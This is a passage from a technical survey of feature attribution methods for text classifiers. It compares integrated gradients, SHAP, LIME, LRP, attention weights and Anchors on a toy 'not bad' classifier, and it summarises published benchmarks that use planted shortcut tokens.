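The completeness axiom rules out both problems by fixing the total. If x′ is the baseline, the input that stands for "no information", the scores must satisfy

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is appealing because it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. A score of 1 then stands for one point of the actual difference between two outputs. With the empty text as the baseline, completeness requires the toy scores to add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The scores of 3 and 2 add up to 5, so gradient times input and occlusion both fail this requirement.

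Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom by measuring the slope along a whole route. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient over the journey, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered. For text, each feature is one number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its features' scores. In the toy example, n and b both equal α at every point. The slope for "not" is therefore −1 + 4α, which rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1. The slope for "bad" is −2 + 4α, which rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The scores are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

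The same averaging handles flat regions. As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough. Most of those points do not correspond to any real text, because a word such as "bad" is only partly present in them.

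The straight line is also a choice. If we go from the empty text to the full one by adding "not" first and then "bad", "not" scores −1 and "bad" scores 2. If we add "bad" first, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores −2. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness alone doesn't determine which route to use. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

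Completeness also has a drawback. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a model behaves near an input.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present, and M the number of words. The score of word i is

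φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of word i is the average change in the output when word i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words. The factorials count these orders. In the toy example, only the order of "not" and "bad" matters. "Not" changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1. "Bad" changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.

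Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing methods, including LIME, describe a prediction as a starting value plus one score per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only such scores that meet three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output, which they call local accuracy. Absent features must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, that feature's score must not fall.

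This is a strong result, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves the choice of v open and that this choice affects the scores. Lundberg and Lee's own version, SHAP, defines v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the words in S. Suppose the four combinations of "not" and "bad" are equally common. The average score is then 0 overall, 0.5 among texts that contain "not", and 0 among texts that contain "bad". Averaging over the two orders now gives "not" 1 and "bad" 0.5, and the total is 1.5 because the starting point has fallen from 0.5 to 0. The classifier and the sentence are the same, but "bad" went from irrelevant to helpful because the comparison changed from an empty review to an average one.

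Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy example because its formula contains only products of words that are either present or absent. They can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each variable because the output stays at zero until both have changed from the baseline to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

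Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of words, which is impossible for a text of 50 words. Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates them from a sample of subsets, using only black-box access. It fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and gives a subset with k of the M words present the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

For a five-word text, the Kernel SHAP weight is 0.2 when one or four words are present and about 0.07 when two or three are. The weight is infinite for the empty and full texts, so the fitted sum must match the classifier's output exactly for both.

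### LIME for text

LIME also fits a weighted sum, but with different samples and weights. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes what LIME's standard code does with a text of d different words.

1. Pick a number from 1 to d at random and remove that many words, also chosen at random. If a word occurs several times, remove every occurrence.
2. Repeat this until there are 5,000 altered texts, and run the classifier on each.
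3. Give each altered text a weight according to how much of the original remains.
4. Fit the weighted sum that best predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

If t is the fraction of words removed, the weight in step 3 is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² )

where ν is the bandwidth, set to 0.25 by default (the code writes it as 25). An altered text that has lost a fifth of its words has a weight of 0.91, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost everything has 0.0003.

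A simpler fit gives equal weight to all 32 ways of deleting words from "The food is not bad". "Not" then scores 1, which is the average of s with "not" present minus the average without it. The same calculation gives "bad" and the other words a score of 0, so the fitted formula is −0.5 + n. This is the best possible linear fit, but it describes the classifier poorly. It is off by exactly 1 for every combination of "not" and "bad", and it predicts the wrong label for two of the four combinations.

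With LIME's actual sampling and weights, the toy classifier gets different scores. These are the values that the coefficients approach with many samples, ignoring the small penalty:

| Fit | "not" | "bad" | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| all deletions equally weighted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| LIME, very wide bandwidth | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At the default bandwidth, LIME gives most weight to texts with few words removed. These usually still contain "not", so "bad" appears to support the prediction. A wide bandwidth gives more influence to texts without "not", where "bad" counts against the prediction, and its score changes sign. Mardaoui and Garreau observed the same sign change in a real example, where the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

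The −0.2 for "The", "food" and "is" is more worrying, because these words have no effect on the toy classifier. LIME removes a random number of words, so the presence of "food" is correlated with how many other words are left. The fit cannot represent the joint term, so it uses this correlation to reduce its error. A user might reasonably take the small negative score to mean that "food" slightly lowers the classifier's output.

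Mardaoui and Garreau's theory is more encouraging for simple models. They prove that LIME's scores settle near fixed values as the number of samples grows. For a linear model, a word's score is approximately its weight in the model times its value in the text. They also show that LIME gives large scores to the pivotal words of simple decision trees. So LIME's trouble here comes from words that act together, as in the common phrase "not bad."

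### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. Each neuron passes on the relevance it received to the neurons that fed it. In a layer that computes weighted sums, the shares are proportional to what each input contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

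Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to neuron j, zⱼ is neuron j's total, and ε is a tiny number with the same sign as zⱼ that prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's biases (its constant terms) absorb. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token scores add up exactly to the output only if all biases are zero. LRP is therefore complete only if we also count the relevance that the biases absorb.

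Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models, need extra rules because they multiply quantities that both depend on the text. An attention layer computes a weight for each token and multiplies it by a vector, called the value, that carries the token's content. One extension, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. The later *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then traces the weights' half further back through the network.

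The attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If xᵢ is a number that goes in, sᵢ the weight that comes out and Rᵢ the relevance that arrives at that weight, AttnLRP passes back

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

AttnLRP's rule for the softmax does not preserve the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a hidden bias. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the layers that rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. Achtibat and colleagues note that the bias term would otherwise absorb about 99% of it.

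The toy classifier needs only the rules for sums and products. The output of 1.5 is a sum of four terms, so the constant receives 0.5, "not" receives −1, "bad" receives −2 and the product receives 4. The product rule splits those 4 points equally between the two words. "Not" ends with −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" with −2 + 2 = 0, the same as the Shapley values. Under CP-LRP's approach, the scores would depend on which word was treated as the attention weight. If it were "not", then "not" would score −1 and "bad" 2. If it were "bad", then "not" would score 3 and "bad" −2.

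LRP takes about as much compute as a gradient. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input gives AttnLRP's scores when computed on a slightly altered network, in which half of every product is frozen. In the toy example, freezing half of 4nb changes the slopes to −1 + 2b and −2 + 2n, which again gives 1 and 0. Their version ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software.

The price is that LRP lacks implementation invariance, so its scores can depend on how someone wrote the program. You and colleagues show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the equal-split rule gives them 6 each and the third number 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 both times. The toy classifier has the same problem. We can rewrite its formula as

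s = 0.5 − n + b(4n − 2)

without changing any output. The product is now worth 2, so b receives 1, and the bracket receives the other 1. Inside the bracket, 4n contributes 4 and the constant −2, so n receives 4/2 × 1 = 2 and the constant −1. The final scores are 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad", where the first version gave "bad" 0.

You and colleagues also compared both LRP variants with occlusion on BERT classifiers of film reviews, and CP-LRP's scores were closer to occlusion's. They suggest that AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax introduces errors. This part of their argument is weaker because it takes occlusion as the reference. When words interact, complete scores generally can't match occlusion scores, so AttnLRP's 1 and 0 are not errors just because occlusion gives 3 and 2. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on tests that remove tokens in order of their scores.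 The objection about multiplication order does not depend on occlusion or on these tests.

*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP rules for transformers ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position, and so lose some of the relevance they are meant to preserve.

### Baselines, logits and probabilities

The choice of baseline can change how integrated gradients ranks words. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros for text, while others use the embedding of a mask token, a padding token or an unknown word. Bastings and colleagues found that, with BERT and one set of film reviews, switching the baseline from zeros to the mask token raised the share of cases in which a planted word ranked first from 59% to 99%. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients did exactly as well as plain gradient times input in all nine of their BERT tests, so the extra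 computation brought no improvement.

The other setting is which output to explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score, the logit s, and converts it to a probability. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), or 0.82 for the toy sentence. With two classes, the choice of output barely matters for most methods. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times a factor that is the same for every word, here 0.15. Occlusion also ranks the words in the same order for either output, because the probability always rises with the logit. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.64, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.44.

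Integrated gradients is different because the multiplier varies along the path, so some parts of the path have more influence than others. On the probability scale, "not" scores 0.22 and "bad" scores −0.02, so "bad" moves from neutral to slightly harmful. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between probabilities and logits made a large difference only to integrated gradients. With three or more classes, a word can also raise one label's probability by lowering another label's logit. Arras and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by explaining the difference between two logits, which shows why the model predicted one label rather than a specific alternative.

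### Two correct answers

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Complete? | Access | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 2 | no | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | no | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | no | outputs | one run per token, plus one |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | yes | weights | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
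| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | yes | outputs | every subset, or a sample |
| LIME, default settings | 1.6 | 0.6 | no | outputs | 5,000 runs |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0 | yes, counting biases | weights | one forward and one backward pass |

*Baseline: the empty text.*

Occlusion and Shapley values give "bad" different scores, and both are correct because they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much s would fall if the reviewer had left out "bad" and kept everything else, which is 2 points. Shapley values divide the 1-point difference between this review and an empty one among the words. "Bad" gets a zero because the large drop in s that it causes alone cancels its equally large half of the joint bonus. The zero therefore doesn't mean that "bad" makes no difference to the label.

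Adding up occlusion scores is the reverse mistake, and as the first section showed, it greatly overstates the effect of deleting both words. Occlusion is useful to an editor deciding which word to change, but an auditor who wants to account for a whole score needs a complete method and should still check which baseline it used.

### Is attention an explanation?

Many text classifiers have attention layers, whose weights can be read as token scores. An attention layer gives each token a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Using these weights as scores requires no extra computation, but they may not show which words the classifier relied on.

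*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show how important each token is, using a range of language tasks. If they do, Jain and Wallace reasoned, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held reliably. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost the same. They often found such weights. If two very different sets of weights yield the same prediction, it is hard to see why one of them should count as the reason for it.

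According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions before a single attention layer combines the results. In the phrase "not bad", the vector at "bad" may therefore carry information about "not" before attention is applied. If the vectors at both positions represent "mild praise", the classifier can shift all its attention from one to the other without changing the output. The attention weights then apply to vectors that correspond only loosely to the words at those positions.

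Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. They also objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that someone inserts afterwards may be ones that the model would never produce. They proposed four tests of their own:

- Replace the weights with equal ones. If the classifier does just as well, attention was not doing much, and the dataset can't settle the question. This happened on some of the datasets.
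- Train the same model from several random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the learned weights and use them in a simpler network that looks at words without their context.
- Train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention.

The best evidence for attention as an explanation came from the test with frozen weights. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the simpler network did significantly better with these weights than when it learned its own. Weights from the models trained to attend differently did poorly on this test. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, and the alternatives are not as good.

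This is a good argument against calling attention weights meaningless, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to explain one prediction. Weights can be useful on average across a dataset and still highlight the wrong word in a given review. Wiegreffe and Pinter also managed to train alternative attention in some cases, and they did not dispute Jain and Wallace's finding about correlations in the same way. The survey describes a third set of experiments, by Serrano and Smith, with a similar result. The tokens with the highest weights generally affected the output more than those with the lowest, but many tokens often had to be removed before the decision changed.

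### Deriving the explanations from the network

Both sides relied on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead took one small attention-based classifier and worked out mathematically what each kind of explanation would be. Their network has a single attention layer, whose parallel parts, or heads, each compute their own weights, followed by a linear layer. With one head, its output has a simple form:

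f(x) = Σ over tokens t of αₜcₜ

An attention explanation scores each token t by its attention weight αₜ. The token adds αₜcₜ to the output, where cₜ is the number that the final layer assigns to the token's value vector, but the explanation leaves out cₜ. Suppose a three-token text has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c values of 0, 2 and −5. The tokens then add 0, 0.6 and −0.5 to the output. Attention ranks the first token highest although it contributes nothing, and the third lowest although it nearly cancels the second. Because attention weights are never negative, they also can't show that the third token counts against the label.

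LIME's scores, for long texts and a wide bandwidth, are roughly proportional to

αₜcₜ − (the same product for the unknown-word token in that position)

This score takes the final layer into account and can be negative. It is near zero when a word contributes about as much as its replacement would, so it depends on the choice of replacement. The gradient has two parts, both multiplied by αₜ. The first describes how the output would respond to a change in the token's content. The second describes the effect of drawing more attention to the token. It is proportional to cₜ − f(x), because extra attention to a token changes nothing if that token already matches the average.

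Gradients and attention sometimes correlate partly because they share the factor αₜ, but they can differ because of the other factors. On one film review, Lopardo and colleagues found that "popular" was the most important word under both ways of combining the heads' weights, but not under LIME or any of the gradient methods.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients provide more useful insights than attention weights alone. The algebra strongly supports this for their network, since the attention explanation discards a quantity that directly determines the output. The same formulas may not describe a network with a dozen layers. The model they studied has no further non-linear layers, and they warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. The result for LIME also assumes that all the words in the text are different.

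Some newer methods combine attention with other information. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) scores a token by comparing its internal vectors with those from a reference text that the classifier does not assign to the label. It multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the average attention weight, then sums the results over all layers. On four sets of reviews, it did better than eleven other methods on tests that delete the highest-scoring tokens. However, Contrast-CAT computes scores with up to 30 reference texts and keeps only the sets of scores that do well when it deletes their top tokens, so it selects its explanations with much the same kind of test that Han and colleagues then use to grade them.

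## Do the explanations recover a rule the classifier is known to use?

An explanation is easiest to check when we already know what the classifier does. Some researchers use classifiers simple enough that we can read the rule from the formula. Others put a rule of their own into the data, train an ordinary neural network on that data, and confirm that the network follows the rule before they apply any explanation method.

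### Simple classifiers and an exhaustive search

Lopardo and colleagues took the first route with Anchors. Their classifiers read a text through TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns it into a list of numbers, one for each word in a vocabulary. The number for a word is m × v, where m is how often the word occurs in the text and v is larger for rarer words:

v = ln((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1

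Here N is the number of texts in a reference collection, and N_w is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, v is 7.2 for a word that occurs in one review and 1.7 for a word that occurs in half of them. TF-IDF ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are identical inputs to these classifiers.

The beam search is hard to analyse, so Lopardo and colleagues replaced it with an exhaustive one. It considers every possible rule, discards those with a precision below 0.95, and keeps the shortest of the rest. If several tie for shortest, it takes the most precise, and it breaks any remaining ties at random. It also uses each rule's exact precision instead of an estimate.

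Real software has to estimate a rule's precision. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, these estimates lead to the same anchor as exact values would, provided that anchor is clearly better than the alternatives. For an 11-word review, their bound requires about 36,000 altered texts per rule for 95% confidence. They therefore compared the default software with a version that tries every rule and estimates precision by sampling. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of words in either. The two versions agreed perfectly on simple word rules. On three kinds of trained classifier, the average similarity was 0.87 to 0.93 for restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 for Yelp reviews, which average 133. The theory is therefore a better guide to the software's behaviour on short texts than on long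 ones.

They first prove that the exhaustive search never returns a rule containing a word that the classifier ignores. Dropping such a word would shorten the rule without changing its precision, so the search would choose the shorter rule.

The default software has no such guarantee. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of zero in a classifier and ran Anchors 100 times on one review. Four of the ten most frequent anchors contained "indie". The researchers suspect that the search procedure is the only cause, and a greedy search can pick up useless words, as it did with "food" in the toy classifier. But they also note that the guarantee fails for the version that tries every rule and estimates precision, so sampling error probably contributes too.

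### A word that disappears when it is repeated

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors returns {very, good}, which is the classifier's rule. If the review contains "very" five times, Anchors returns only {good}.

This happens because Anchors removes each occurrence of a word outside the rule independently with probability 1/2. When the rule contains only "good", the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" remains. If "very" occurs m times, Anchors removes all of them with probability 2^(−m), so the precision of {good} is 1 − 2^(−m).

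| Times "very" occurs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of {good} | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.969 | 0.984 |

With four occurrences of "very", the shorter rule's precision is just below the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor must include both words. With five, it is above the threshold, and the anchor is the shorter rule. In 100 runs of the default software on each version of the review, the anchor lost "very" at the predicted point, with some variation between runs. With a threshold of 0.99, the same problem would appear at the seventh "very".

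The same thing can make an anchor badly misleading. The toy classifier from the first section treats "bad" as negative unless "not" is also present. For a long review with one "bad" and five uses of "not", the rule {bad} has a precision of 0.969, because at least one "not" remains in nearly every perturbed sample. Anchors would report that if the text contains "bad", the label is positive.

LIME avoids this because it removes every occurrence of a word at once. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that when a classifier requires several words together, LIME gives them all the same score, however often each occurs. Occlusion is even more sensitive to repetition than Anchors. If "very" occurs twice, occlusion gives both copies a score of zero.

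### Two routes to the same label

Now suppose the classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". The review to explain contains all three words. Lopardo and colleagues prove that the exhaustive search returns {good}, whatever the threshold. The rule {not, bad} is just as precise but one word longer.

LIME gives positive scores to all three words, "good", "not" and "bad". For a long text and a very wide bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about 0.7 for "good", about 0.2 each for "not" and "bad", and nearly zero for the other words. These scores identify every word the classifier uses but do not show how the words combine, since a reader could mistake the scores for the weights of an ordinary sum.

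In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran LIME and Anchors on this classifier and on one that checks only for "good". LIME's output differed between the two classifiers, but the anchor was the same. A developer who saw only the anchor {good} could not tell whether the classifier could also assign the positive label for another reason.

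Repetition complicates this too. Suppose the classifier accepts either "not" with "bad" or "very" with "good", and the review contains all four words. If each occurs once, the two pairs are equally good anchors, and the search picks one at random. If "very" occurs four times, {good} alone meets the precision threshold, at 0.953. It needs one fewer "very" than before because "not" and "bad" sometimes preserve the label when every "very" is removed.

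### Linear classifiers and small networks

Most classifiers weigh many words instead of checking for two or three. The simplest of these, a linear classifier, multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient λ, adds the results to a constant λ₀, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Each occurrence of a word therefore adds c = λv to the total, where v is the word's inverse document frequency.

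When Anchors deletes words at random, the total becomes a sum of many independent coin flips, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. If a is the number of occurrences of a word that the rule protects, then

prec(A) ≈ Φ(μ/σ), where μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ c(m + a) and σ² = ¼ Σ c²(m − a)

The sums run over the distinct words in the text, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Protecting one occurrence of a word whose c is positive raises the average total by c/2 and makes the total less variable. Precision rises more when c is larger.

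Words therefore enter the anchor in order of coefficient times inverse document frequency, and words that count against the label never enter. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for the exhaustive search with the bell-curve formula in place of the exact precision. The approximation requires that every word in the text has a nonzero coefficient and that the rule covers at most half of the text. The ordering also requires that λ₀ is not too negative.

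This order can differ from the order of the words' contributions. Suppose "great" occurs once with c = 3, and "good" occurs four times with c = 2. "Good" contributes 8 points and "great" only 3, but Anchors selects "great" first because it ranks words by the effect of a single occurrence. LIME ranks "good" first because its scores for a linear model follow each word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which grows with the number of occurrences.

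To test the prediction, Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic classifiers, which are linear, and neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on three sets of reviews. For the networks, they replaced λ with the gradient of the output with respect to each word's TF-IDF value, because a network behaves almost linearly near any one input. They ran the default software ten times on each positive review and compared the anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, first for all positive reviews and then for those where the classifier's probability of "positive" was below 0.75.

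| Classifier | Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | all | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network | all | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network | below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10-layer network | all | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network | below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20-layer network | all | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
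| 20-layer network | below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

Two sets of four words that share two have a similarity of 0.33, so a value around 0.8 is a close match and 0.32 is a poor one. Lopardo and colleagues say that the results confirm their theory, which is fair for the uncertain predictions. For confident ones, the default software's random choice among short rules weakens the match. Most people will run Anchors on confident predictions as well as uncertain ones, and on long reviews they can't rely on the anchor to contain the classifier's most heavily weighted words.

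The networks' results surprised Lopardo and colleagues, who had expected anchors to follow the gradient multiplied by the whole input. They suggest computing the gradient ranking directly when the network's weights are available, since this is faster than Anchors and avoids its randomness. These networks represent texts as unordered word counts, so the ranking may not carry over to a transformer such as BERT.

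### LIME and Anchors on the same reviews

Lopardo and Garreau compared anchors and LIME on logistic classifiers for the same three kinds of review. They ranked the words of each review by their true contribution, which is the coefficient times the TF-IDF value. If the anchor had four words, for example, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top four words with the top four in the true ranking.

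| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: overlap with the true top words | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors: overlap with the true top words | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIME: seconds per explanation | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors: seconds per explanation | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME found almost all of the right words and took less than a second. Anchors was just as fast on short restaurant reviews but averaged over half a minute on IMDB's long film reviews. The standard deviation there was 165 seconds, so some explanations must have taken several minutes.

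The comparison of words favours LIME. For a linear model, LIME's scores estimate almost exactly the true contribution of each word, whereas Anchors searches for a set of words sufficient to keep the label. A test of how often the label stays the same when only the chosen words are kept would similarly favour Anchors. But the choice of measure explains only a small part of the gap. Anchors scored only 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on IMDB even when measured against the ranking predicted by the theory of Anchors.

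Lopardo and Garreau also tried a classifier in which "good" had a coefficient of 5, "love" had −1 and every other word had 0. LIME gave non-zero scores to both "good" and "love", but Anchors returned only "good". The anchor therefore doesn't explain why a review that repeats "love" was only barely classified as positive.

### Is leaving words out a fault?

In the case with two routes, Anchors does what it is designed to do, which is to find a short condition that is enough for the label, and "good" is enough. The 2023 analysis calls this result satisfying, but Lopardo and Garreau, in their comparison of the two methods, say they would have expected both to highlight all three words. The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. An anchor is useful for showing what was enough for the label in this example, but it is a poor guide to which words the classifier uses.

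One can look for a second route with little extra work by deleting the anchor's words from the review and, if the label stays the same, running Anchors again. In the example, deleting "good" leaves a positive review whose anchor is {not, bad}.

Dropping "very" from the anchor is harder to defend, because the classifier rejects every review that lacks it. The anchor {good} passes only because random deletion rarely removes all five copies of "very", and a user who sees the anchor cannot know this. Lopardo and Garreau rightly call this behaviour undesirable. In principle, the remedy is simple. If Anchors deleted all copies of a word together, as LIME does, {good} would have a precision of 0.5 however often "very" occurred.

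The appearance of "indie" is an error under any reading of "sufficient", because the classifier ignores that word. A wider beam and more samples should make this error rarer.

### Planting a shortcut in a trained network

Results about word counts may say little about networks that read words in context. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained realistic classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, and checked whether token scores could find it. They invented new tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, so that nothing else could give those tokens a meaning. We can call two of them #0 and #1. They used three types of shortcut:

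- **Single token.** A text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts stand in for real ones that span several words, such as "3 out of 10".

To make a planted example, Bastings and colleagues drew a text from the original data, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the special tokens into some of the original texts and left the label unchanged. This prevented the network from relying on one token alone or treating every text with a special token as a planted example.

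They did this with three datasets. SST2 consists of snippets from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens. IMDB has full reviews, about ten times as long. The third contains Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not, with 9% marked toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM on each dataset. An LSTM is an older and much smaller kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

Two checks confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On a test set containing only planted examples, every network scored at least 99.7%, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Since the planted label often contradicts the rest of the text, a score near 100% means that the special tokens override everything else. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks could still classify ordinary texts almost as accurately.

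Bastings and colleagues then measured precision and mean rank. Precision here is the share of the special tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning in first place if there is one special token or in the top two if there are two. It is unrelated to the precision of an anchor. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the special tokens. A perfect method would have a mean rank of 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others.

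### Which methods found the planted tokens?

Each cell gives the precision results for BERT, in per cent, on SST2, IMDB and the toxicity data, in that order. LIME used 3,000 altered texts and integrated gradients used 1,000 steps, except with the padding baseline, where 100 and 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results.

| Method (BERT) | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
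| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 99, 99, 99 | 99, 87, 99 | 100, 96, 100 |
| Gradient, mean | 41, 41, 41 | 44, 38, 45 | 42, 41, 44 |
| Gradient × input | 29, 59, 41 | 58, 35, 43 | 31, 50, 47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 71, 99, 70 | 58, 64, 50 | 71, 61, 47 |
| The same, explaining probabilities | 48, 80, 28 | 48, 47, 29 | 56, 48, 29 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 79, 28, 36 | 27, 47, 46 | 14, 27, 18 |
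| LIME, unknown-word token | 98, 99, 100 | 88, 77, 59 | 77, 71, 78 |
| LIME, mask token | 98, 93, 99 | 62, 76, 58 | 78, 67, 70 |
| LIME, words erased | 94, 100, 94 | 63, 78, 59 | 65, 74, 58 |

The plain gradient norm beat every more elaborate method on the two-token shortcuts, and no method clearly beat it on the single-token shortcut, even though other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. LIME did almost as well when the shortcut was a single token, but when there were two it often missed one.

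The order changes completely for the LSTM:

| Method (LSTM) | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 95, 100, 37 | 50, 50, 54 | 51, 52, 56 |
| Gradient, mean | 28, 25, 59 | 23, 27, 48 | 28, 20, 60 |
| Gradient × input | 100, 100, 100 | 76, 35, 68 | 92, 81, 88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100, 100, 100 | 72, 67, 95 | 83, 79, 95 |
| The same, explaining probabilities | 93, 75, 100 | 69, 66, 93 | 68, 77, 87 |
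| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 100, 100, 100 | 88, 71, 71 | 71, 81, 78 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 100, 100, 100 | 84, 66, 85 | 85, 80, 66 |
| LIME, words erased | 100, 99, 100 | 72, 73, 96 | 77, 77, 70 |
| Random scores | 6, 0, 3 | 10, 1, 7 | 10, 1, 6 |

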